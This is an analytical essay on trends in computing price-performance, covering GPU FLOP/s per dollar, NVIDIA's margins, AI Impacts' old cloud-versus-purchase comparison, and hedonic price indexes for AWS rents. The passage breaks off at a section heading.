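The choice of number format can affect how fast hardware appears to improve. An H100 is 15 times as fast in BF16 as in FP32, so a series in FP32 misses most of what its designers added for neural networks. In a 2019 estimate by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16 and every 1.8 years in FP16 with fused operations, which multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI distrusts the fastest of these because the method left only nine data points. Among 91 GPUs in Epoch AI's own data, the doubling time in FP16 was about 2.3 years, which is not clearly different from its FP32 result. Number format alone therefore may not explain the gap between 2022 and 2026.

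**Best chip or average purchase.** The measured rate of progress depends on whether one tracks the best chip or the average purchase. By Epoch AI's measure, the best value in late 2024 was the TPU v6e, one of Google's tensor processing units for AI. It was still the best at the end of 2025, and its score had risen by less than 4 percent, all of it from inflation. Over the same five quarters, the average purchase improved by a factor of 2.2.

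Export controls can also shift the average. NVIDIA made the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The H20 scored about 0.3 and accounted for a tenth of all spending in the third quarter of 2024. It almost disappeared from the data after the United States banned its export in April 2025. Without the H20, the improvement would have been about 2.1-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

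**Launch price or transaction price.** A launch price is easy to find for a gaming card, but most data-centre chips have no public list price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from news reports, statements by executives and the value of orders. It uses one price per chip throughout, except for the H100 and its close relative the H200, where it uses a price for each year:

| Year | H100 price in the 2026 estimate | Range in Epoch AI's sales data |
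|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30,000 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| 2024 | $28,000 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| 2025 | $26,000 | $22,000 to $30,000 |

The prices imply a fall of 13 percent in two years, or about 7 percent a year. But the price ranges in Epoch AI's documentation of its chip sales data allow for anything from a 37 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The best evidence is a remark by Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, that the company had sold 4 million chips of this generation outside China for $100 billion. That averages $25,000 each, but both numbers look rounded, and he gave no prices for separate years.

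These yearly prices make it possible to test rents against purchase prices for a single chip. If a cloud provider's H100 rent fell by 13 percent between 2023 and 2025, it would have matched the fall in the H100's purchase price but lagged far behind the improvement in performance per dollar of the average purchase. The theory that old chips must compete on price with new ones predicts a larger fall. A GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000, so a buyer who can get either should pay no more than about $15,000 for an H100. However, few buyers were still paying $26,000. Quarterly spending on H100s and H200s dropped from $23 billion in late 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025, so the late price is weak evidence of what a large buyer would have paid.

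Without the inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in performance per dollar is 45 percent instead of 49. Rental prices are in current dollars, so 45 percent is the right figure to compare them with. The adjustment matters more when prices change slowly. For example, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent in constant dollars over the 12 quarters, and about a third of that increase came from the adjustment.

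The nominal rate can also replace the older estimate of value loss in the competitive rent formula. If a chip loses value as fast as performance per dollar grows, 45 percent growth means a continuous loss of 37 percent a year instead of 32 percent. This raises the rent in the worked example from $2.77 to $3.06 an hour.

**Peak or achieved speed.** Apart from the Passmark check, all these estimates use speeds from specification sheets. AI Impacts assumed that real speeds were lower by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the trend unchanged. That assumption may be less safe for recent chips, which do arithmetic so fast that memory and networking often limit them. If utilisation fell from 40 to 30 percent between two generations, a doubling of peak speed would raise achieved speed by only 50 percent. Epoch AI does not correct for this and warns that the gain on a particular program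 can differ substantially from the gain in peak speed.

Epoch AI prices the chip alone, while most cloud rents also cover the server. In one 2023 cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s costs about 38 percent more than its GPUs. Blackwell chips carry a broadly similar premium when customers buy them in racks of 72, so leaving out the server probably affects the estimated level of price-performance more than its trend. However, in a small set of public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend over time. If smaller providers typically pay these prices, their hardware costs fell more slowly than the price of the chip.

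### The margin inside the hardware price

A hardware price already contains a markup. Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after the cost of production, so with a gross margin g:

price = production cost / (1 − g)

At a margin of 75 percent, the price is four times the cost. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A provider that rents out NVIDIA chips therefore has to cover NVIDIA's profit before it makes any of its own.

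Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own use or rented them out through their clouds, so there was no sale price to record. Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which includes the partners' profit but nothing for Google or Amazon as the designers. For NVIDIA's chips, it uses the full sale price.

This largely explains why the TPU v6e scores 5.9 times an H100. In the chip table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026, a v6e has 93 percent of an H100's performance and costs about $4,059, so its lead comes entirely from its price. If Google sold the chip at a gross margin of 75 percent, it would cost about $16,000 and its score would fall to 1.5. At the same margin, Amazon's Trainium2, listed at $4,000, would drop from 4.4 to 1.1. The TPU would still be better value than an H100 by this measure, but a GB200 would beat it.

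Mixing the two kinds of price also affects the trend. For NVIDIA's main chips (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300), performance per dollar rose 2.8 times over the period, compared with 2.5 times for all 24 chips. The other chips scored higher, but their share of spending fell from 31 to 20 percent.

The method will be harder to maintain from 2026. As Epoch AI notes, pricing TPUs at what Google pays is fair only while Google is their sole direct customer, and Google has begun selling them to others. Once those sales enter the data at market prices, the average price of a TPU could jump even if the chip hasn't changed.

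The same issue affects the rent-to-hardware ratio. If Google rented out a TPU v6e and an H100 at the same price per unit of performance, the TPU's ratio would be nearly six times as high, using Epoch AI's chip prices. Google would earn the chip designer's profit through the TPU's rent, whereas NVIDIA would already have earned it on the H100 through the sale price.

### What a change in NVIDIA's margin does to the trend

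NVIDIA takes most of the spending, so its margin largely determines the average. On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October, compared with 75.0 percent the quarter before and 73.4 percent a year earlier. These figures cover the whole company, including networking equipment and gaming cards, so the margin on AI chips alone may be different.

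Rearranging the formula shows how margins affect price-performance:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per dollar of production cost) × (1 − g)

Changing the margin by a few percentage points changes the price by a larger percentage, because production cost is only a small share of the price. The table starts from a margin of 74.8 percent and holds production cost and performance fixed.

| New gross margin | Change in FLOP/s per dollar |
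|---|---|
| 80% | −21% |
| 71.5% | +13% |
| 60% | +59% |
| 50% | +98% |

If strong competition halved NVIDIA's price in this way over five years, growth in FLOP/s per dollar would rise from 49 to about 71 percent a year, then return to 49 percent once the margin stopped falling. A forecaster who extended the trend from those five years would be treating a one-off loss of pricing power as permanent technical progress.

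There is little sign that this happened during the Blackwell transition. Morningstar put NVIDIA's adjusted margin at 75 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2023, and NVIDIA reported an adjusted margin of 73.5 percent for the same quarter of 2025. At a constant production cost, that decline would have improved performance per dollar by 6 percent over two years. Epoch AI's average rose by a factor of 2.6 between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, so almost all of the gain came from other sources.

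Margins can also fall without chips getting cheaper. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of NVIDIA's filing, gives the company's margin forecast for the next quarter as 71 to 72 percent. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports an expected margin of 72 to 73 percent for the following year, after NVIDIA absorbed higher costs. If prices stayed the same, a drop from 74.8 to 71.5 percent would mean that production costs had risen 13 percent.

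Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that some of the largest buyers will in many cases pay over 15 percent more for servers shipped from early 2027, because memory has become so expensive. A 15 percent price increase lowers FLOP/s per dollar by 13 percent, which cancels about four months of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

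## The early comparison that made cloud computing look hundreds of times dearer

AI Impacts left cloud computing out of its hardware trend based on one Amazon machine, the c4.8xlarge, whose price it checked in April 2015 and again in October 2017. After the second check, it concluded that renting computation in the cloud cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as getting it from purchased GPUs. With a gap that large, hardware would be a tiny part of the rent, and there would be little reason for rental and hardware prices to move together.

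Almost all the gap came from comparing different kinds of chips and different measures of speed. On similar hardware, renting a server for three years cost roughly two to four times as much as buying it.

### The two comparisons

AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* gives the 2017 rent as $0.621 an hour for a customer who paid for three years in advance. It takes the machine's speed from a result that a user reported in 2015 from Geekbench, a benchmarking program. The result was 97.5 gigaFLOPS (GFLOPS), or 97.5 billion operations a second, on a test that multiplies matrices in FP64, a format with 64 bits per number.

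Dividing the rent by the speed gives $6.4 × 10^-3 per GFLOPS-hour (a billion operations per second for an hour). AI Impacts put a purchased GPU at $3.4 × 10^-6 per GFLOPS-hour, with its price spread over three years. On these figures, renting cost about 1,870 times as much as buying.

AI Impacts also gave an "optimistic" rental cost of $3.2 × 10^-4. It thought that the hardware might have become up to twice as good since 2015, and that Geekbench might have understated its speed by up to a factor of ten. Allowing for both in full divides the cost by 20 and brings the ratio down to 94.

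AI Impacts made an error in converting the purchase price of GPU computing to an hourly price. It converted $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS into $1.1 × 10^-7 to $1.1 × 10^-5 per GFLOPS-hour, but three years is 26,298 hours, so both ends should be ten times higher. The error doesn't affect the headline ratio, because $3.4 × 10^-6 is the correct conversion of a price of about $0.09 per GFLOPS. There is also a smaller discrepancy in the summary table, which lists three years of cloud computing at $158 per GFLOPS, when a rent of $0.621 gives $167.

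The earlier comparison had produced a much smaller gap. In AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, the same machine rented for $1.1653 an hour, or $316 per GFLOPS over three years. The cheapest combination of a CPU and a GPU cost $3.22 per GFLOPS to buy, so renting looked about 100 times as expensive. AI Impacts thought a cheaper cloud provider might halve that.

The ratio rose from about 100 to 1,870, even though the rent nearly halved, because the estimated hardware price fell much further. In 2015 AI Impacts used measured speeds and counted the CPU that each GPU needs. In 2017 it used peak speeds from specification sheets and counted only the GPU, which cut the hardware price by a factor of 36. AI Impacts did not believe that GPUs had improved nearly that much in two years, and attributed the discrepancy to "error and noise".

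### Where the factor of 1,870 comes from

The c4.8xlarge was a CPU machine. AWS's *Now Available*, the launch announcement from January 2015, describes 18 cores running at 2.9 gigahertz, with up to 16 operations per cycle in FP64 or 32 in FP32. If each core does that many, the peak is 835 GFLOPS in FP64 and 1,670 in FP32. The Geekbench result was 12 percent of the FP64 peak.

Mohammadi and Bazhirov (2017), in *Comparative benchmarking of cloud computing vendors with High Performance Linpack*, measured much higher speeds on the same type of machine. Linpack, the test used to rank the world's top supercomputers, solves a large system of equations in FP64. The c4.8xlarge reached 530 GFLOPS with default settings and up to 640 with one thread per core, or 5.4 to 6.6 times the Geekbench figure. AI Impacts was right to suspect that Geekbench understated the speed, but its full allowance of a factor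 of 20 was too large, because it implies 1,950 GFLOPS, which is above the machine's peak even in FP32.

To separate the other differences we need a price for the hardware. In 2015 AI Impacts found a server with four processors for $30,000, of which the processors made up $22,000. Suppose for now that the c4.8xlarge was equivalent to one of those four processors and a quarter of the rest of the server. The ratio then breaks down like this:

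| Difference between the rented machine and the purchased GPU | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed in FP64 instead of FP32 | 2.0 |
| Geekbench result instead of peak speed | 8.6 |
| CPU instead of GPU, by price per GFLOPS at FP32 peak | 37 |
| Whole server instead of bare chip | 1.4 |
| Three years' rent instead of the purchase price | 2.2 |
| All of them multiplied, before rounding | 1,870 |

Only the factor of 2.2 measures the difference between renting and buying. The factor of 37 reflects a real difference between the two kinds of chip, though peak speeds probably exaggerate it. AI Impacts thought the peak figures for GPUs could be up to ten times too high, whereas the c4.8xlarge reached 77 percent of its peak on the Linpack benchmark.

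Using the best Linpack result instead of the Geekbench one reduces the 2015 ratio from about 100 to 15. A rented CPU then costs $48 per GFLOPS over three years, compared with $3.22 for a purchased GPU system.

### The comparison on similar hardware

AI Impacts' 2017 summary already seems to compare CPUs with CPUs. It lists purchased CPUs at $0.71 per GFLOPS, which would make the rented machine about 240 times as expensive. But the CPU speeds came from a version of Geekbench that gave relatively high figures, and AI Impacts had seen results differ fivefold between versions. Two years earlier, the cheapest CPU it could find had cost $11 per GFLOPS.

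A safer comparison leaves out speed and divides the rent by the price of a similar machine. Three years at $0.621 an hour costs about $16,300, which is about 2.2 times $7,500, a quarter of the price of the $30,000 server. At the April 2015 rent of $1.1653 an hour, three years cost about $30,600, or 4.1 times the hardware price.

This depends on how the 36 virtual CPUs that Amazon rented out correspond to physical hardware. AWS confirms that they were 18 cores with two threads each, but those cores were on two processors rather than one, apparently with nine on each. Geekbench's report on a c4.8xlarge lists two processors with 18 cores between them, and ServeTheHome's *New AWS EC2 c4 instances benchmarked* also found that the machine spanned two processor sockets. If the machine occupied two processors as expensive as those in the $30,000 server, the hardware would have cost $15,000 and the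 ratios would be 1.1 in 2017 and 2.0 in 2015.

The true hardware cost is unknown because Intel made the chip specially for Amazon and AI Impacts did not name the processors in its server, but a second price gives a similar answer. AI Impacts found Intel's Xeon E5-2699, an 18-core chip of the same generation, for $5,190. Adding 36 percent for the rest of the server, as in the four-processor machine, gives about $7,080 and a 2017 ratio of 2.3. Amazon probably paid less than the retail price, which would raise the ratio.

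The difference in dates matters more, because the ratio of 2.2 compares a rent from October 2017 with a server price from April 2015. If server price-performance had improved as fast as AI Impacts estimated for GPUs, equivalent hardware would have cost $4,200 to $5,300 by October 2017, and the ratio would be 3.1 to 3.9. CPUs may well have improved more slowly, so a range of 2 to 4 for 2017 seems fair.

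Some of that is running cost. AI Impacts estimated that three years' electricity for a machine with one E5-2699 would cost $694, and adding this to the $7,500 lowers the ratio from 2.2 to 2.0. How the rest divided between other costs and Amazon's profit is unknown. As a rough comparison, the GPU provider in the earlier worked example, which made no excess profit, would have a rent-to-hardware ratio of 1.8 over three years, or about 1.5 if it sold every hour. The 1.5 figure is the better guide here because a prepaid customer pays for every hour. Amazon was probably earning a markup on the c4.8xlarge, but far less than a 100-fold one.

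*Birds in the Clouds* (2017) describes moving a model of bird populations from a local cluster to the cloud. Modelling each species took 1,600 core-hours, which cost an estimated $192 on the cluster, including equipment, electricity, labour and facilities. Amazon's on-demand price for the same computation was slightly lower, at $180. Microsoft's cloud cost $246, or $374 with a software fee.

*From Bare Metal to Virtual* (2018) found a much larger gap. A supercomputing institute that had built its own cloud compared its non-profit fee with the price of a similar Amazon machine, prepaid for one year and with two terabytes of storage. Amazon's price was about $7,337 a year, or 11.7 times the institute's fee. Part of the difference comes from the method, since the institute spread its hardware costs over five years and counted hardware and staff but did not mention electricity or buildings. The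 ratio also covers storage as well as processing. Even so, it is less than an eighth of the lowest ratio that AI Impacts calculated in 2017.

### How far the rent fell between 2015 and 2017

AI Impacts' two quotes for the c4.8xlarge imply that its rent fell by 47 percent in two and a half years, or about 22 percent a year. Amazon's on-demand prices fell much less. The machine cost $1.856 an hour at its launch in January 2015. AWS's *The New M4 Instance Type* announced a 5 percent cut that June for on-demand and one-year terms, and did not mention three-year terms. eWeek's *AWS to Modify Computing Capacity Pricing Downward Dec. 1* reported that on-demand and reserved prices were cut further in late 2016, by up to 25 percent depending on the region and operating system.

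Together, the cuts lowered the on-demand price modestly in Amazon's cheapest region. AWS Marketplace's *CentOS 7 (x86_64)* (2014), a software listing with an archived copy from January 2017, gives hourly prices for the machines that could run it. The price of the c4.xlarge, a smaller machine in the same family, had fallen 14 percent, from $0.232 to $0.199. It had launched at exactly an eighth of the c4.8xlarge's price, so the larger machine probably cost about $1.59 by then. The further cuts AWS announced in May 2017 were for other payment terms and for a different family of machines.

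AI Impacts' 2015 quote was 37 percent below the on-demand price and its 2017 quote was 61 percent below it, though both were supposedly for the same three-year prepaid term. Amazon may have greatly increased its discount for long commitments, or AI Impacts may have copied a one-year price in 2015, since 37 percent is closer to the usual discount for a one-year commitment. If the discount had also been 61 percent in 2015, the rent that year would have been about $0.72 an hour, and the rent-to-hardware ratio would have been 2.5 instead of 4.1.

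Whether rents kept up with hardware depends on which prices are used. Based on the quotes, FLOP per dollar of rent rose by 88 percent in two and a half years, while FLOP per dollar of hardware would have risen by 42 to 78 percent at AI Impacts' estimated rate. Based on the on-demand prices, FLOP per dollar of rent rose by 17 percent in two years, while hardware would have improved by 32 to 59 percent at the same rate. Prices for one machine can't settle the question, and price indexes that cover many machines over the same years are better evidence.

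### What is left of AI Impacts' conclusion

GPUs were far cheaper than CPUs for work that suited them. The measured 2015 figures were $3.22 per GFLOPS for a GPU system and at least $11 for a CPU, a gap of more than three times, and the 2017 peak figures suggest a much larger one. AI Impacts noted that GPUs reach these speeds only on highly regular parallel calculations. Neural networks use such calculations, so for a laboratory with steady work, buying GPUs was a much better deal than renting a c4.8xlarge. But a laboratory could also rent GPUs, since the Marketplace listing includes Amazon's GPU machines, at $0.972 an hour for the smallest p2 model in one region.

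AI Impacts assumed that costs other than hardware explained part of the gap, but thought they were unlikely to explain a factor of 100 to 1,000. In a 2018 exchange of comments under its article on hardware trends, it called cloud prices extremely high and said it did not fully understand why. One reader of the 2015 comparison treated the gap as profit, but suspected that counting cooling, repairs and maintenance would bring Amazon's margin well below "50 fold". Those costs matter, but the choice of chip and the way speed was measured account for far more of the gap.

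AI Impacts gave the trend in cloud prices little weight because the price of computation might have only a small influence on them. The principle is sound, but the influence was larger than a ratio of 1,870 implies. The prepaid rent was 2.2 to 4.1 times the server's purchase price, so the purchase price was roughly a quarter to a half of the rent. If that price had halved and Amazon had passed on the full saving and changed nothing else, the rent would have fallen by 12 to 23 percent.

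## Price indexes for rented CPU time

Cloud providers seldom cut the price of an existing machine. More often they add a better machine at a similar price, and customers who move to it get more computing for the same money. A useful price index has to count that as a fall in price. Economists have built two such indexes for Amazon's CPU machines, one American and one British. In the American index, prices fell by 7 to 9 percent a year between 2009 and 2016, about half as fast as the price of computation on purchased processors. In the British index, they fell by 18 percent a year between 2010 and 2018, slightly faster than hardware prices.

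### How a hedonic index works

Suppose a new machine costs 10 percent more than an old one and has 50 percent more memory. Whether it is a better deal depends on what customers normally pay for memory. A hedonic price index uses regression to estimate that amount from the prices of many machines, then removes the effect of quality from the change in price.

Byrne and colleagues collected 4,079 on-demand prices for AWS machines from archived web pages. The prices covered 55 configurations, two operating systems and three American regions. For each pair of neighbouring quarters they estimated an equation of this form:

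ln(price) = constant + a × ln(processor power) + b × ln(memory) + c × ln(storage) + other features + d × Q

Q is 0 in the earlier quarter and 1 in the later one, so d measures the price change that remains after accounting for the machines' features, including the operating system and region. In one pair of quarters d was −0.329, and since e^−0.329 is 0.72, quality-adjusted prices fell by 28 percent. The index links the changes for all the pairs. Using a separate regression for each pair allows the value of a feature to change over time, which a single regression for all eight years would not.

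The size of a and b determines how much the index adjusts for better hardware. At the median estimates, doubling a machine's memory raised its price by 55 percent, while doubling its processor power raised it by 16 percent. An index using these estimates therefore adjusts much more for extra memory than for extra processor power.

AWS doesn't publish sales of each machine, so every listed price has the same weight in the regressions. This can delay the effect of a new generation on the index. Suppose AWS adds as many new machines as it already lists, and each new one costs 30 percent less than an old one of equal quality. The index falls by about 16 percent at first, because half of the listed machines are still old. It falls by the full 30 percent only when AWS withdraws the old ones, although a customer who switches on the first day saves 30 percent immediately.

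### Amazon's prices from 2009 to 2016

Byrne and colleagues report that prices fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year over the whole period, with a fall of 5.1 percent a year up to the end of 2013 and 10.5 percent a year afterwards. The 6.9 and 10.5 percent figures don't match their quarterly index. The index fell from 100 in early 2009 to 48.72 at the end of 2016, a compound rate of 8.9 percent a year. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2016, it fell by 14.5 percent a year. The comparisons below use the quarterly index.

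Prices changed in about a third of the quarters, and the change was statistically significant in two. The largest change was a 28 percent drop in the first quarter of 2014, when AWS replaced most of its range with machines that cost about the same but were much better. The index then did not move for seven quarters, until it fell 13 percent in early 2016.

Microsoft began posting its cloud prices in early 2014 and Google did so late that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was responding to this competition, and their indexes for two other AWS products support this. The price of storing the first terabyte of data fell by 65 percent in the same quarter, and quality-adjusted database prices fell by 41 percent in the next one. A new competitor would affect all three products at once, whereas disks and processors are different hardware with different costs and are unlikely to have both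 become much cheaper to provide within six months.

### Why the British index fell faster

*Cloud Computing and National Accounting* (Coyle and Nguyen, 2018) presents price indexes for cloud services in the UK. In *Statistics for the Digital Age* (Coyle, 2019), the price series for Amazon's machines falls by 72 percent over 35 quarters, or 13.5 percent a year, without adjusting for quality. With the adjustment, it falls by 83 percent, or 18.3 percent a year.

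Even the unadjusted British prices fell faster than the adjusted American ones, so quality adjustment can't be the only reason for the difference. The choice of machines also matters. The British series follows two popular sizes, "large" and "xlarge", from one generation to the next, so it approximates the prices paid by a customer who always moves to the current model. The American index also includes old models for as long as AWS lists them. The British series also runs almost two years longer.

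Differences in how the indexes adjust for quality add to the gap. Coyle and Nguyen divide the price by the machine's processing performance. When AWS launched its M5 machines in November 2017, it claimed 14 percent better performance than the M4 at the same price, which lowers the price per unit of performance by 12 percent. With the median processor coefficient from the American regressions, the same improvement would lower the quality-adjusted price by only 2.7 percent, even if AWS had withdrawn every M4 on the same day.

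The British method is better suited to a forecast based on FLOP per dollar because it measures the price of processing. The American index is a better guide for a company that rents ordinary servers and also cares about memory and storage.

Inflation may explain a little of the difference. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the British series to the end of 2022 and deflates it by a general price index. If the earlier figures were also deflated, cash prices would have fallen about two percentage points a year less than those figures show. In the extended series, prices kept falling after the mid-2010s but more slowly.

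### Almost no measured change from 2017 to 2019

US government statisticians later tested the adjacent-quarter method on prices from AWS, Microsoft and Google to see whether it could improve the official producer price index. Their data covered the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019.

For AWS, the estimated change was exactly zero in six of the eight pairs of quarters. Prices fell by 2.9 percent in early 2018, soon after the M5 launch, and rose by 6.9 percent in late 2018, but neither change was statistically significant. Microsoft's prices rose by a total of 3 to 8 percent over the two years, depending on which measure of processor frequency the model used. Google changed neither its prices nor its products until the last quarter, when a change in processor frequency moved the estimate by about 0.1 percent.

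These results are weak evidence that rented computing stopped getting cheaper. In the AWS models, the coefficient on processor power went from 1.9 in 2017 to −0.8 in 2019. Taken literally, a faster processor made a machine cheaper by 2019. Each provider used only a few processor models, and bigger machines had more of everything, so there was little information for separating the effect of processing power from that of the number of virtual CPUs. Without a reliable estimate of what processing power is worth, an index can't correctly account for the improvement when a new processor is introduced. AWS has also stopped publishing the rating of processor power that these models and the earlier index used.

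### Rents beside the price of purchased processors

Coyle and Hampton also measured the cost of computation on purchased CPUs by matching the chips' release prices with their results on SPEC, a set of industry benchmarks based on real programs. SPEC measures both the time a machine takes to finish one task and its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. Throughput is the better measure for parallel work because it reflects the work of all of a chip's cores.

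On the integer throughput benchmark, the cost of computation fell by 22 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 11 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, after inflation. (Coyle and Hampton's tables give these rates as base-10 logarithms, so 22 percent appears as 10.9.) The floating-point throughput figures are 21 and 9 percent.

The table applies these rates to the years the American cloud index covers. It shows how much more computing a dollar bought at the end of each period than at the start. The processor figures allow for inflation of about 1.5 percent a year, because the cloud prices are in current dollars.

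| Period | Rented AWS machines, American index | Purchased processors, integer throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 to end of 2013 | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| End of 2013 to end of 2016 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Whole period | 2.1 times | 4.9 times |

On these figures, the whole gap opened before 2014, when AWS passed on little of the improvement in processors for almost five years. After that, its prices fell about as fast as processor prices. This later match is less precise than it looks, because the processor rates are averages over a decade. If we use the average of all four SPEC measures, processors improved by a factor of 2.5 in the earlier period and 1.3 in the later one. AWS would still have fallen behind before 2014, but it would have made up some of the difference afterwards.

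The British index, by contrast, fell 83 percent over 35 quarters, so a pound bought 5.9 times as much processing at the end. Purchased processors improved by a factor of about 4.6 over the same years, or 5.3 after inflation. A customer who always moved to the current machine therefore did at least as well as a buyer of processors.

### A direct comparison from 2015 to 2025

In *Cloudspecs*, Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis ran the same programs on successive generations of AWS machines instead of using hedonic regression. They tested machines designed for heavy computation, starting with the C4 family from 2015, and divided each machine's speed by its on-demand price in Virginia. They then estimated the improvement in AMD's server processors from list prices, core counts, clock speeds and published figures for the work done per clock cycle.

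| | Period | Gain in performance per dollar | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS machines, SPEC integer benchmark | 2015 to 2025 | About 3 times | 12% |
| The same, without Amazon's own processors | 2015 to 2025 | About 2 times | 7% |
| AMD server processors at list price | 2017 to 2025 | 1.7 times | 7% |

Excluding Amazon's own chips, rented and purchased processors improved at the same rate. Steinert and colleagues conclude that rented CPU time has improved so little because progress in server CPUs slowed, not because cloud margins rose. The evidence supports this explanation of the trend, but it can't show whether margins were high throughout. The AMD estimate also uses specifications rather than measured speeds, and it covers only processors, not the rest of the server.

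Amazon's own processors, called Graviton, account for much of the remaining gain. They probably cost Amazon less partly because it doesn't pay Intel or AMD a profit margin on them. If so, some of the improvement is a one-off saving. The gain also varies by program. On two in-memory database systems, performance per dollar improved by only 2 to 2.5 times in ten years.

Memory per dollar on AWS hardly changed, except in 2016, when AWS introduced memory-heavy machines that offered 3.3 times as much memory per dollar as the best machines designed for computation. Steinert and colleagues write that improvements in memory on AWS closely track the market for purchased hardware, where the price of memory fell by a factor of about three in ten years, but this match depends on customers switching to the memory-heavy machines. Memory bandwidth per dollar doubled on AWS and tripled for purchased hardware.

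Customers got these gains only if they moved to newer machines. According to Steinert and colleagues, AWS has not lowered the on-demand price of any machine since 2018. AWS did cut GPU prices in June 2025, but the claim appears to hold for CPU machines. The list price of a C4 machine has therefore not fallen since 2018, even though the same money now buys up to three times as much computation on a newer machine.

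This contradicts the theoretical prediction that old and new chips rent for the same price per unit of useful work. The prediction assumes that customers switch whenever they can save money, but many don't, because moving software takes time and some programs need changes to run on Graviton. In theory, one could measure progress by tracking the rent of one machine for several years, but in this market that method would show none.

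### Why the American index fell behind

Processor prices, in current dollars, changed by 18.5 percent a year and the American rental index by 8.9 percent, a gap of about ten percentage points. Several explanations are plausible, and they probably all contribute.

The price of a rented CPU machine should follow the cost of the whole server, not just the processor. The median regression coefficients suggest weights of about 25 percent for processing and 75 percent for memory. Memory prices fell by about 10 percent a year in the decade that Steinert and colleagues cover. If they fell at the same rate in the earlier years, the weighted cost of the hardware would have fallen by about 12.5 percent a year, which alone would remove more than half of the gap. The calculation is rough because the years don't match and the coefficients varied a lot from quarter to quarter, but it shows that processor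 prices fell too fast to be a fair benchmark for this index.

Electricity, buildings and staff probably explain less of the gap, since they hold back rents mainly when chips get cheaper rather than faster.

Weak competition fits the timing better than any explanation based on costs. Until 2014, AWS was the only one of the three big providers that posted prices, and almost all of its prices' lag behind hardware built up before then. A provider without close rivals can keep the savings from better hardware until a competitor appears. If AWS did this, its markup would have risen each year up to 2013 and then fallen abruptly.

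The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was still not working well, even after the arrival of Microsoft and Google. Steinert and colleagues found smaller providers charging as little as a fifth of the big three's prices for ordinary virtual machines. These findings mainly concern the level of prices. Rented and purchased processors have improved at similar rates since 2015, which suggests that the markup on CPU time, whatever its size, has not risen much.

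### What discounts could hide

Both indexes use on-demand prices, so they would miss any growth in discounts. Such growth would explain the whole gap in the American index only if the typical customer's discount had risen from zero in 2009 to 58 percent in 2016.

Discounts of that size existed, such as the 61 percent off the c4.8xlarge for prepaying three years. *Statistical analysis of Amazon EC2 cloud pricing models* (2018) examined spot prices from September to November 2016, when customers still bid for spare machines. A bid of 30 percent of the on-demand price secured a machine more than 90 percent of the time, depending on its type. A customer who moved everything from on-demand to one of these terms could have kept pace with hardware, but could make that switch only once. Byrne and colleagues expect customers' prices to fall faster than the index during the switch, then follow the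 same trend as before.

The best evidence on discounted prices comes from the CMA's *Appendix F*, which uses confidential data from Microsoft for 2018 to 2022. It covers the five services with the most revenue and adjusts for inflation but not for quality. The price of the median product in each service fell by at most 20 percent over the four years, and in some services by less than 5 percent. Between 30 and 50 percent of the products in each service became more expensive.

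Average prices for whole services varied far more. One fell by 60 to 70 percent and another more than doubled, mainly because customers moved between products. The CMA puts limited weight on these results, partly because a customer who pays more may be getting a better product. It removed the services' names from the published version, so some may have little to do with CPU time. Still, there is no sign in the figures that discounts on existing products were growing fast enough to hide a steep fall in prices.

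Google's list prices from 2020 to 2023 show a similar pattern. Most products became slightly cheaper after inflation, while the average price fell by 30 to 60 percent in four of the five largest services. The CMA also warns that falling prices do not prove there is competition. If a provider's costs fall faster than its prices, its profit margin grows even as customers pay less.

### CPU rents up to 2026

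Hourly prices for new CPU machines have started to rise. FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud's New Normal* compares generations of AWS's general-purpose M machines, which have 4 gigabytes of memory per virtual CPU. The price of the machine in its example fell from $0.350 an hour in the first generation to $0.192 in the fifth and sixth, and has risen with each generation since. The last reduction, between the third and fifth generations, was 28 percent.

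A higher hourly price doesn't necessarily make computation more expensive, because the newer machines are also faster. If a new machine is 20 percent faster and costs 5 percent more, a dollar buys 14 percent more computation. But the price increases reduce what customers gain from better processors. Until the fifth generation, falling hourly prices added to that gain.

Memory prices are also pushing rents up. In 2026 several providers, including the European companies Hetzner and OVHcloud, raised prices and linked the increases to the cost of memory. Fortune reported that server prices were due to rise by over 15 percent in early 2027. If they do, more rent increases are likely. If the server's purchase price makes up a quarter to a half of the rent, as it did for the c4.8xlarge, a provider that passed on a 15 percent increase in full would raise its rent by about 4 to 8 percent.

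The effect should be larger for machines with a lot of memory and smaller for those designed mainly for computation. It also makes CPU rents a poor guide to the price of AI computation over the next few years. Higher memory prices can raise the rent of an ordinary server even while processors improve, and a regression that gives memory three times the weight of processing would then show rented computing becoming more expensive.

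## What providers' costs and accounts show

To tell how much of a rental price is profit, we need to know what it costs to own the same hardware, or how much the companies that rent it out earn. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the same AI training runs on rented and owned hardware. Renting cost about twice as much as owning, and the ratio did not clearly change between 2016 and 2023. Most of the difference probably comes from costs that their ownership estimate leaves out. Cloud companies' profits vary widely. AWS has earned far more than its cost of capital for about a decade, while CoreWeave's operating income in 2026 has not covered its interest.

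### Where an hour's rent goes

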